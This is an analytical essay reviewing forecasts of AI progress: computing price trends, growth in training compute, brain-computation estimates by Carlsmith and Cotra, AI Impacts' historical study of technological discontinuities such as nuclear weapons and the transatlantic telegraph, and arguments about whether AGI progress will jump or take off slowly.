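Epoch AI's latest figures use a different method. It took 24 kinds of AI chip and worked out how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in about 5.8 years. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66% a year, which puts the tenfold increase at between 4.5 and 7.5 years. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number (the precision), so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. This avoids a fault that *How Much Progress Has There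 Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs* (2026) finds in "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress that mixes different precisions.

The table sets AI Impacts' rates beside Epoch AI's latest one.

| What a dollar buys | Period | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | 1940s to 2000s or 2014 | 5–5.6 |
| FLOPS | 1940s to 2000s | 7.7 |
| FLOPS or instructions per second | About 1990–2015 | 4 |
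| Single-precision FLOPS, GPUs | About 2011–2017 | 10–16 |
| Single-precision FLOPS, GPUs | 2011–2020 | 17 |
| Half-precision FLOPS, GPUs | 2015–2020 | 10 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-adds, GPUs | 2015–2020 | 5 |
| Performance adjusted for precision, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

AI Impacts' finding of a slowdown is sound for general-purpose arithmetic on retail GPUs, but it is a poor guide to AI chips, whose recent progress is closer to the long-run rate. The evidence on AI chips covers only three years, though. Their performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes their performance per dollar look better.

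The 2015 forecast depends heavily on how fast prices are assumed to fall. At a tenfold fall every twelve years, the wait for brain-level TEPS at $100 an hour would have been about 20 to 39 years, not 7 to 13. Epoch AI's prices allow a rough check of the forecast. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought around 9 × 10¹⁰ half-precision FLOPS, so chips matching AI Impacts' converted estimate for the brain would cost between about $100,000 and $3.9 million, or $4 to $150 an hour spread over three years. These figures use peak speeds and leave out electricity and the networks that connect the chips, which is a serious omission for an estimate about communication. Still, the hardware seems to have become affordable roughly when AI Impacts guessed it would. These figures cover the cost of running something as big as a brain, but not the cost of training it first.

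### Spending grew faster than prices fell

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much computing the largest AI experiments had used, and AI Impacts ran two guest posts on it. In one, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) reported OpenAI's estimate that computing use had grown 300,000-fold in six years, from the image-recognition program AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. That is a doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold rise every year. Carey took AI Impacts' price trends and assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. If so, falling prices explain at most about a quarter of the growth, measured in factors of ten, and the rest has to come from higher spending.

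Carey asked how long anyone could afford this. He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The United States had spent about 1% of a year's national income on the Manhattan Project, which in 2018 would have been $200 billion. An experiment would reach that size in five or six years. A company with $20 billion to spend would have to stop after about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would buy another three or four. He concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. (His footnotes confuse 0.97 years per tenfold rise with 0.97 tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings the limits forward by a few months.)

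Carey then compared the trend with AI Impacts' estimates for the brain. Taking their median as 10¹⁸ FLOPS, he calculated that simulating a brain for the eighteen years of a childhood would take 7 million petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOPS.) The trend would pass that mark within 3.5 years. After another 14 months of growth, it would reach the amount needed to simulate three centuries of thinking, which is how long a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played to become superhuman. Repeating the evolution of nervous systems was out of reach for decades on any of his assumptions. He thought human-level AI was probably easier than the evolution milestone implied, but he couldn't say whether it would come before or after the Go milestone.

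Growth slowed well before the money ran out. Carey's projection called for an experiment of about 13 million petaflop/s-days by early 2022. The largest model by then in Epoch AI's list is Google's language model PaLM, published that April, which used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, some 450 times less than projected. This doesn't refute Carey, who had called his figures upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop sooner, but the trend was a bad one to extrapolate. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero out of its own trend for frontier models because AlphaGo Zero and a sister program distort the result. In Epoch AI's list, AlphaGo Zero is recorded as using only 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times fewer than Carey's figure for the program.

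The point about spending has held up much better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Measured in factors of ten, extra spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. Epoch AI has also estimated that spending on large models grows 2.4-fold a year. Compared with growth in computing of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, that would put spending's share at about three-fifths. Another Epoch AI analysis found that each year the chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Faster chips account for a little over a quarter of that growth.

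Fast growth in spending also makes uncertainty about the brain's computing power matter less, at least for a while. Suppose two estimates of that power differ by a factor of a thousand. If only prices change, the dates they imply are 12 to 36 years apart on Carey's range of price trends. If the computing used in training grows fivefold a year, they are a little over four years apart. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Starting from $500 million per training run, costs growing 3.5-fold a year would pass Carey's $200 billion ceiling in just under five years. After that, much of the growth would again have to come from falling prices.

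Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, questioned whether OpenAI's data on the rapid growth of computing meant that very capable systems were near, as people usually assumed. Garfinkel pointed out that if computing had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. In other fields, such as drug development, people tend to worry when spending soars and results don't keep up.

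In a footnote, Garfinkel wrote that a more hopeful reading would require someone to estimate the minimum computing power that matches the brain, show that it will be available before growth hits its limits, and argue that having it is nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. AI Impacts' pages are relevant to the first two steps but hardly to the third.

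Garfinkel expected that, without major changes, progress would soon slow and people would be underwhelmed by how far it had got. Growth in computing did slow, to about two-thirds of OpenAI's rate when measured in factors of ten, but progress did not. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. The new way of training used for reasoning models may be the sort of major change he had allowed for. Either way, he was right that a faster rise in computing is not by itself a reason to expect AI sooner.

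### Carlsmith's brain estimate and Cotra's forecast

Open Philanthropy examined the brain question at much greater length to inform its views on AI timelines. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, describes consulting more than 30 experts and using four methods. In the report, Carlsmith thanks AI Impacts for unpublished research comparing brains and computers, Grace for comments, and Bergal for research on the physical limits of computing.

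Carlsmith gave most weight to estimating how much computing it takes to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. A second method scales up from artificial systems that already do the job of some part of the brain, much as Drexler had done. A third starts from the minimum energy that physics requires for computation. The fourth, like the TEPS estimate, uses communication within the brain as evidence of its capacity, but Carlsmith relied on this method much less than AI Impacts had.

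The important change was that Carlsmith asked throughout how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's *tasks*. AI Impacts had collected figures for anything from matching the brain's abilities to simulating its chemistry, and Carey took their median. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. His central figure is a thousand times lower than Carey's, and about a tenth of the low end of AI Impacts' converted range.

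His colleague Ajeya Cotra used that figure in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which forecast *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Carey, she estimated the computation needed to train such a system and compared it with quantities from biology. She put a human lifetime at 10²⁴ operations, based on 10¹⁵ FLOPS for about a billion seconds (some thirty years), and evolution at about 10⁴¹. Several other estimates fell between these two. They were based on how much data a neural network roughly as large as the brain would need, and she gave them most of the weight.

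Cotra also let every part of the calculation change over time. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, or fall tenfold in a little over eight, which is between AI Impacts' long-run rate and its slower recent ones. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computing required, and that spending on a single training run would grow until it reached 1% of national income, the ceiling Carey had used. This gave a probability for each year, with a median of around 2050.

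PaLM partly tested Cotra's lifetime anchor in 2022, when its training passed 10²⁴ operations and the model was nowhere near transformative. Cotra had given that anchor only 5% of the weight, because current methods need far more experience than a child does. The same caution applies to any date based on the brain's computing power alone, including the ones AI Impacts worked out in 2015.

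## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Forecasts like Carey's and Cotra's extend trends into the future, so they can go badly wrong if a trend suddenly breaks. Between about 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how often this happens and to which kinds of trend. It wanted a base rate for AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page by Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, reports the results and was last substantially revised in April 2020.

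### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers collected examples by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs, and offering a bounty, which the magazine Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong historical case. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this produced around ninety suggestions, and the researchers had yet to start or finish investigating about fifty of them.

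The researchers then needed a metric for each suggestion. If someone proposed that fishing hooks became far stronger in 1997, they might look for data on the strength of hooks, on what hooks cost per year, or on how many fish one hook catches. Their choice depended largely on what data they could find. They avoided metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics closely related to ones they already knew had jumped.

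For each data point, they next decided what the earlier points would have led people to expect. They treated progress as linear (the same amount every year) if the curve did not bend upwards, and leaned towards exponential (the same percentage every year) in doubtful cases. They seldom tried any other shape. If progress had clearly sped up, they began a new trend at the third point of the faster period, so a single surprising advance did not immediately change what they expected next. The earlier rate was simply the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, and the size of the jump followed from it:

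years ahead of trend = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier rate per year) − years since the last point

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns exactly to its old trend doesn't count as having jumped.

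A jump of 10 to 100 years is a *moderate* discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years is *large*. But when a trend is noisy, new data will often differ from the forecast by decades. A researcher therefore also judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts calls a jump *robust* if it was.

The method can't measure a jump from zero, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The researchers required at least two earlier points, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. The first aeroplane can therefore count as a discontinuity only on an older metric, such as the speed of the fastest ocean crossing, and not as an infinite jump in the speed of aeroplanes. Without this rule, almost every invention would be a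 discontinuity in some metric, but the rule also means that the study provides little evidence about how often wholly new abilities appear.

### Nuclear weapons and explosive power

The standard example of a technological jump is the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match a given mass of the explosive. Early gunpowder, which the researchers date to about the year 800, scores 0.5. The best explosive before the bomb, hexanitrobenzene, scores 1.85 and appears in their data at 1942. "Fat Man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500. On an exponential trend, the calculation is:

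earlier rate = ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 years = 0.001146 per year

years ahead = ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ 0.001146 − 3 = about 6,800

Explosives had been improving by a little over 0.1% a year, and then one weapon was 2,400 times better than anything before it. AI Impacts puts this jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It reports that the jump also represents more than three thousand years of progress on a linear trend, or on an exponential one that excludes gunpowder. That is a considerable understatement for the linear trend, which gives about 3.8 million years on the same figures. The number of years therefore means very little by itself, but the jump is large under any sensible fit.

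There is no sign that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts bases its estimate of their cost on an anecdote in which the pilot of Fat Man's plane told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. That works out at $16,800 for the explosive power of a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. Actual TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, and the same power from ammonium nitrate about $5,600. The researchers warn that the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover the whole bomb.

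*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that the early bombs cost about as much as conventional explosives for the same power. It then compares the cost per death, which is probably closer to what the military was paying for. By that measure, the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing even with the Manhattan Project included, but the large gain took several years to arrive, with nuclear weapons about ten times cheaper by 1950.

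To explain the difference, AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements in them and can usually find many small ones. Power per kilogram matters to someone loading an aircraft, but cost-effectiveness matters more. The idea is plausible, but one case with such poor price data is weak evidence for it.

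AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons were so far ahead of earlier weapons because atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. Many people instead attribute the jump to the nuclear chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this threshold explains how a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, which is a separate question from why nuclear weapons were so far ahead of earlier ones.

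### Penicillin, a jump that wasn't there

Penicillin transformed medicine, and treating syphilis was one of its main uses, so the researchers expected a jump in US syphilis figures. They found no jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend, either in deaths between 1916 and 2015 or in cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

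Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took that drug. The older drug was so terrible to take that people were less likely to be treated at all, so the researchers also considered the full burden of treatment, including the suffering. They had no numbers for this, but treatment roughly seemed to have already been improving very quickly, since not long before, doctors had been giving patients mercury or deliberately infecting them with malaria. Grace is cautious about both the effectiveness and the burden, and penicillin may still have been a jump against other infections, which the study didn't cover.

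Progress also turned out to be smooth in two cases from AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a two-year-old trend. Progress in computer chess was so regular that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend is noticeable.

### The 2020 count

Grace reported the results on 13 April 2020. The opening of her post gives the number of trends as 37, but her summary and the main page both give 38. In those trends the researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. The same event can cause jumps in several trends, and the 88 came from 63 events. Most occurred in trends too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. Only fifteen events were robust, and ten of those were large:

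| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
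| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

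The George Washington Bridge is the smallest of the ten jumps, equal to just over a century of earlier progress. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, notes that the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. This percentage depends on how the researchers divided their subjects into trends. The pyramid accounts for three of the twelve, because the researchers tracked three versions of "tallest structure" that were identical in ancient Egypt. Nine of the 21 subjects had such a jump, although three of those nine concern speed across the Atlantic.

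On average, each trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or 0.1%. AI Impacts also gives a rate of 0.02% a year across all the years it considered, but thousands of years of poor ancient data lower that figure. At 0.1% a year, a given trend, in AI or anything else, has about a 3% chance of such a jump in the next thirty years.

Large robust jumps are rare, but they supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. The yearly rate is therefore the right number for estimating whether next year will bring a jump, while roughly 14% is a better starting point for estimating whether a particular level of performance will arrive in a jump.

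The count had grown over time. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called them rare. Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but later suggestions were better, and the researchers kept finding jumps where they weren't looking for them. By calculating more systematically, they also found many that nobody would notice on a graph, though she was less sure how much those mattered.

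### What the jumps had in common

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Explosives also improved faster after the first nuclear weapons, going from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though Grace wanted somebody to check it before anyone relied on it.

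The number of jumps varied with the kind of metric. Sixteen of the trends tracked what AI Impacts calls *product features*, qualities of a usable object that are good to have but aren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Only three metrics were meant to capture the overall value of a technology after its costs, and none of them jumped. That fits the idea that progress is smoother on what people care about most. But value is also the hardest to measure, and Grace acknowledged that the researchers were more likely to have missed jumps there.

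Four of the ten large events involve crossing the Atlantic, and Grace convincingly explains two of them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped suddenly, even though aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually for sixteen years.

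The missile shows the same effect more clearly. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it is given at the start. Grace estimates that any missile able to cross the Atlantic had to travel at about 7,000 knots, when the record for carrying weapons across was below 300, so the first one to make the trip was bound to be centuries ahead of the trend. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have seen the jump coming, so a discontinuity in one metric isn't necessarily a surprise to a forecaster who watches another.

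Other jumps seem to have depended more on what people happened to want. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a giant ship would be a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, and it was meant to frighten people. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody wanted one.

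Most of the jumps came after 1800, but most of the data is also from that period. Jumps have not obviously become more frequent since then. Counting moderate ones, there were nine robust events after 1900, and seven of them had happened by 1960.

### Objections to the historical method

The researchers chose cases because somebody thought they looked abrupt, so the 32% can't be the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts says so repeatedly and offers its results only as a loose upper bound. It also qualifies that bound, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that part. The selection bias still seems likely to be much larger than the effect of these omissions. It also affects comparisons between kinds of trend, since people may be better at spotting jumps in the height of buildings than in the physics of light.

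The choice of curve can also make jumps appear or vanish. The two series for the Royal Navy's largest warships contain 19 of the study's 88 jumps, on the usual assumption of linear or exponential growth. But the ships grew along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it reaches infinity at a definite date, here in the late 1860s. Against that curve all 19 disappear, and the *Great Eastern* falls from 400 years ahead to 11 or 13, which would remove it from the list of large jumps. AI Impacts reports both results and keeps to its usual rule. This seems the better choice, because a researcher who may pick any curve after seeing the data can explain away almost anything, and a forecast of infinitely large ships was not a good one. (On many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.)

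Small changes in the metric can matter as much. The first telegraph cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for 140-character messages, the length the researchers chose. But it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The Eiffel Tower has two scores for a similar reason. In 1889 it was almost ten thousand years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had risen by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year since prehistory. It was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, which had recently risen faster. The researchers counted only the second score as robust. The results therefore depend heavily on their judgement about which trends are clear, which is the part of the method that other people would find hardest to repeat.

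Judgement is less helpful where there is hardly any data. The pyramid's figure of 8,500 years depends on a rate calculated from two earlier heights, 5 metres and 13 metres, thousands of years apart, so a single lost building could change it enormously. The researchers nevertheless called it robust, presumably because a structure 62.5 metres tall would be surprising on almost any reading of such a record.

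The work also contains more ordinary mistakes. Grace's post puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at around one mile, but the calculation of 227 years uses about 17 kilometres (more than ten miles). The main page lists six jumps in warship displacement, while Grace lists eight. AI Impacts warns that many minor errors probably remain. Grace said she wouldn't be surprised if one or two of the ten large events changed, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. Changes that small wouldn't alter the general picture, provided the original selection of trends was reasonable.

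Some of the jumps also followed a sharp increase in spending. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A LessWrong reader argued that a jump caused by a sudden increase in spending is different from a technological one, because people can look at budgets and judge whether such an increase is likely. Another replied that money had caused several of AI Impacts' discontinuities. The first reader accepted this but insisted that the two kinds of jump should be distinguished.

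For nuclear weapons, the effects of a high minimum price and a late discovery are hard to separate. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the price can't be the whole explanation. If the United States had long known that a bomb was possible but expensive, it could have saved up for one. Instead, it began almost as soon as it realised a bomb was feasible, which suggests that the bomb was worth building before anybody knew it could be built, and that the late discovery caused the spending.

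The most sweeping objection came from a reader who thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging risk. With enough hindsight and enough variables, the reader argued, anyone can find a smooth line through the Industrial Revolution or a pandemic. The reader preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to react to them, as they were for the Aztecs even though European shipbuilding may have improved gradually. This is a fair point about consequences, but it is weaker as a criticism of the count, because AI Impacts fixed its metrics and thresholds and then found jumps in more than half of the trends. As AI Impacts had noted in its discussion of nuclear costs, a smooth metric is also useful to forecasters if they find it beforehand.

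### Sempere's base rate

Estimating a base rate requires a sample of technologies that weren't chosen for being abrupt. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had also searched for jumps in his earlier *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a subject he took from AI Impacts' list of suggested research projects. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped. This let him include technologies with no usable numbers, but he had to rely much more on his own opinion. He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

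Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the 50 (24%) as having a big one. To compare this with AI Impacts' stricter standard, he assumed that a third of the big ones would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to about 10%, well below AI Impacts' 32%.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the gap was to be expected. AI Impacts had thrown out weak candidates before it collected any data, so its 32% describes only the strong ones. The two lists had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Sempere thought this supported his assumption of a third, though he agreed that eight cases were very few. The researcher also pointed out that Sempere's entries ranged in breadth from robotics to condoms, and that a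 broad field is more likely to contain a jump. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones.

Among the technologies with a big jump, the average time from first mention to first jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. Sempere didn't trust that average, because printing and several others have histories that go back a thousand years or more. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. Multiplying that rate by his estimated 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump again gives 0.1% a year.

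The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere was timing the first jump in a whole technology, while AI Impacts was averaging all the jumps in a single metric, and his 10% comes from an assumption about how many of his cases would pass AI Impacts' test. They also disagree about individual cases, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. Sempere thought it absurd not to count this fall as large and robust, but AI Impacts had left it out because prices had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Still, Sempere started from a list that AI Impacts didn't help choose, and he too found that a substantial minority of technologies had a big jump.

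## Should progress toward human-level AI be expected to jump?

Historical base rates are only a starting point for AI, which could be an exception. AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on 23 February 2018, two years before it reported its full count of jumps. It reasoned that someone who knew nothing in particular about AGI should think a large jump very unlikely, because it had by then verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress in any technology. It then examined eleven reasons why AGI might be different and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Many people who had thought about the question disagreed, so it left the matter open.

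A jump in AI progress could give one group a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else, or it could make the arrival of AGI a single event instead of a long series of releases. AI Impacts thought both outcomes arguably require a large jump, so the importance of planning for them depends on how likely such a jump is.

The starting estimate needs some adjustment. AI Impacts last revised the page in May 2020, a month after publishing its count, but the page still mentions only about five examples and calls the base rate "extremely low". The count suggests starting with a probability of about 14% that a particular level of performance, such as AGI, will arrive in a jump. That is probably too high, given how the researchers chose their trends, but even about 7% would be a serious possibility.

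### The arguments that AI is different

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. People are vastly more successful than their closest relatives, although little evolutionary time separates them. A small evolutionary step somewhere near human intelligence therefore seems to have made an enormous difference, and a small step in AI research might too. In a second version, the evolutionary step was mainly a bigger brain, so giving an AI system more hardware should make it disproportionately better.

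AI Impacts replied that evolution selected for short-term survival and social success, not for the things people turned out to be good at, such as physics. It is unclear that early humans were so much better than other hominids at the things it selected for. A developer who aimed at human achievements from the start could probably build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat worse. People may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a whole population share what one member discovers. If hardware brought such large returns, developers would buy huge amounts of it long before they reached AGI, leaving no cheap gains at the end.

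Developers have since increased spending on training several-fold a year, much as the hardware reply predicts. The reply about evolution gives a reason why engineers might find a smoother path than evolution did, but it doesn't show that such a path exists. AI Impacts rated the argument from evolution weak and named some findings that would make it compelling, such as individual people being radically better than apes at some mental skill that evolution was plausibly selecting for.

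An intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each round of self-improvement would be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts included it because growth that sped up enough would look much like a jump to the people living through it. It replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so has to explain why. It knew of no such explanation but suspected that candidates existed. This is probably its weakest reply, because nobody had counted feedback loops the way AI Impacts counted jumps, and a loop in which the product does the research is unusual.

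Progress might also jump if intelligence depends on a single key insight. If the idea is simple, someone might find it in one step, and if it is also valuable, that step would bring a lot of progress at once. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and some people think that the mental moves needed for the game of Go are nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. It argued that anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those inventions needs a strong reason, and it knew of none. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, may already be the key insight. If so, most of the remaining work is adding hardware, which people would normally expect to be gradual.

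Progress might also be smooth technically but sudden in usefulness. For example, boats can improve steadily for centuries and then become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts responded with the example of an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than if they travel just under. If current guns reach only 100, makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed jumps but value for money doesn't. AI Impacts described this as a theoretical argument and cited only nuclear weapons in support. The argument also assumes that makers know where the threshold is. If they cross it by accident, they won't have spent extra to reach it, and value for money could jump too.

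A related argument places the threshold at human ability. People do most of the world's work, so a machine slightly better than they are might be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in skill and that a machine's lead over any one person varies from task to task, so there is no single point at which machines become competitive. It said it would reconsider if the range of human skill turned out to be very narrow.

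The argument from sudden deployment is that software is cheap to copy, so once a developer has one AGI system, there could soon be millions. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused, since almost every product costs more to develop than to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. In a more specific version of the argument, searching for a design probably takes far more computing than training it, and training far more than running it, so whoever succeeds in the search will have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts gave the same answer but was less sure it had understood the strongest form of this version.

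Several of these replies amount to saying that if the proposed cause produced jumps, history would contain more of them. They depend on the base rate that the arguments were meant to override, so a reader who doubts the base rate will find them all weaker. This matters most for abilities that never existed before, because AI Impacts left every rise from zero out of its count. It discussed that gap under the heading "Starting high". The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the size of an albatross first, so perhaps AGI will also start high on some measure that matters. AI Impacts replied that an important new ability would cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is a good reply as long as somebody is already tracking the right broader measure, but AI Impacts conceded that it might have failed to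 look properly at very broad ones.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts later examined how wide the range of human ability is by recording how long machines took to cross it. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any person, and Go programs took more than 30. Image recognition programs took about three years to get from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

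The board games are good evidence against the idea that machines pass from the worst human players to the best almost at once. Chess programs could beat casual players for decades before they could beat the champion, and there was no obvious moment when they became "as good as people". Even an untrained adult has spent a lifetime recognising objects, so the figure for images covers a much shorter range and doesn't show that crossings are getting faster. But chess is one skill, and for much of those 49 years very few people spent large sums on it. A system that improved at many skills together, with billions of dollars in funding, could cross the range much sooner.

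Another argument for a jump is that skills develop unevenly. A car that can drive safely without human help must be good enough at the hardest part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that something like this should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet jumps are uncommon even though such replacements are common. People can also start using a machine's better skills early, as drivers already do with computer navigation. However, AI Impacts admitted that this doesn't work for every skill, because nobody can give a human driver a computer's speed.

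### Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff

Christiano, who had by then left the day-to-day questions of AI Impacts to Grace, reached a similar conclusion in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. He also thought that this version would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. The essay appeared on 24 February, a day after AI Impacts' page and the same day as Grace's blog post *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018).

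Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so his "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. He pointed out that AI would also change the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would have large effects before the powerful ones arrive. People who expect a fast takeoff think some factor makes those weaker systems much less useful.

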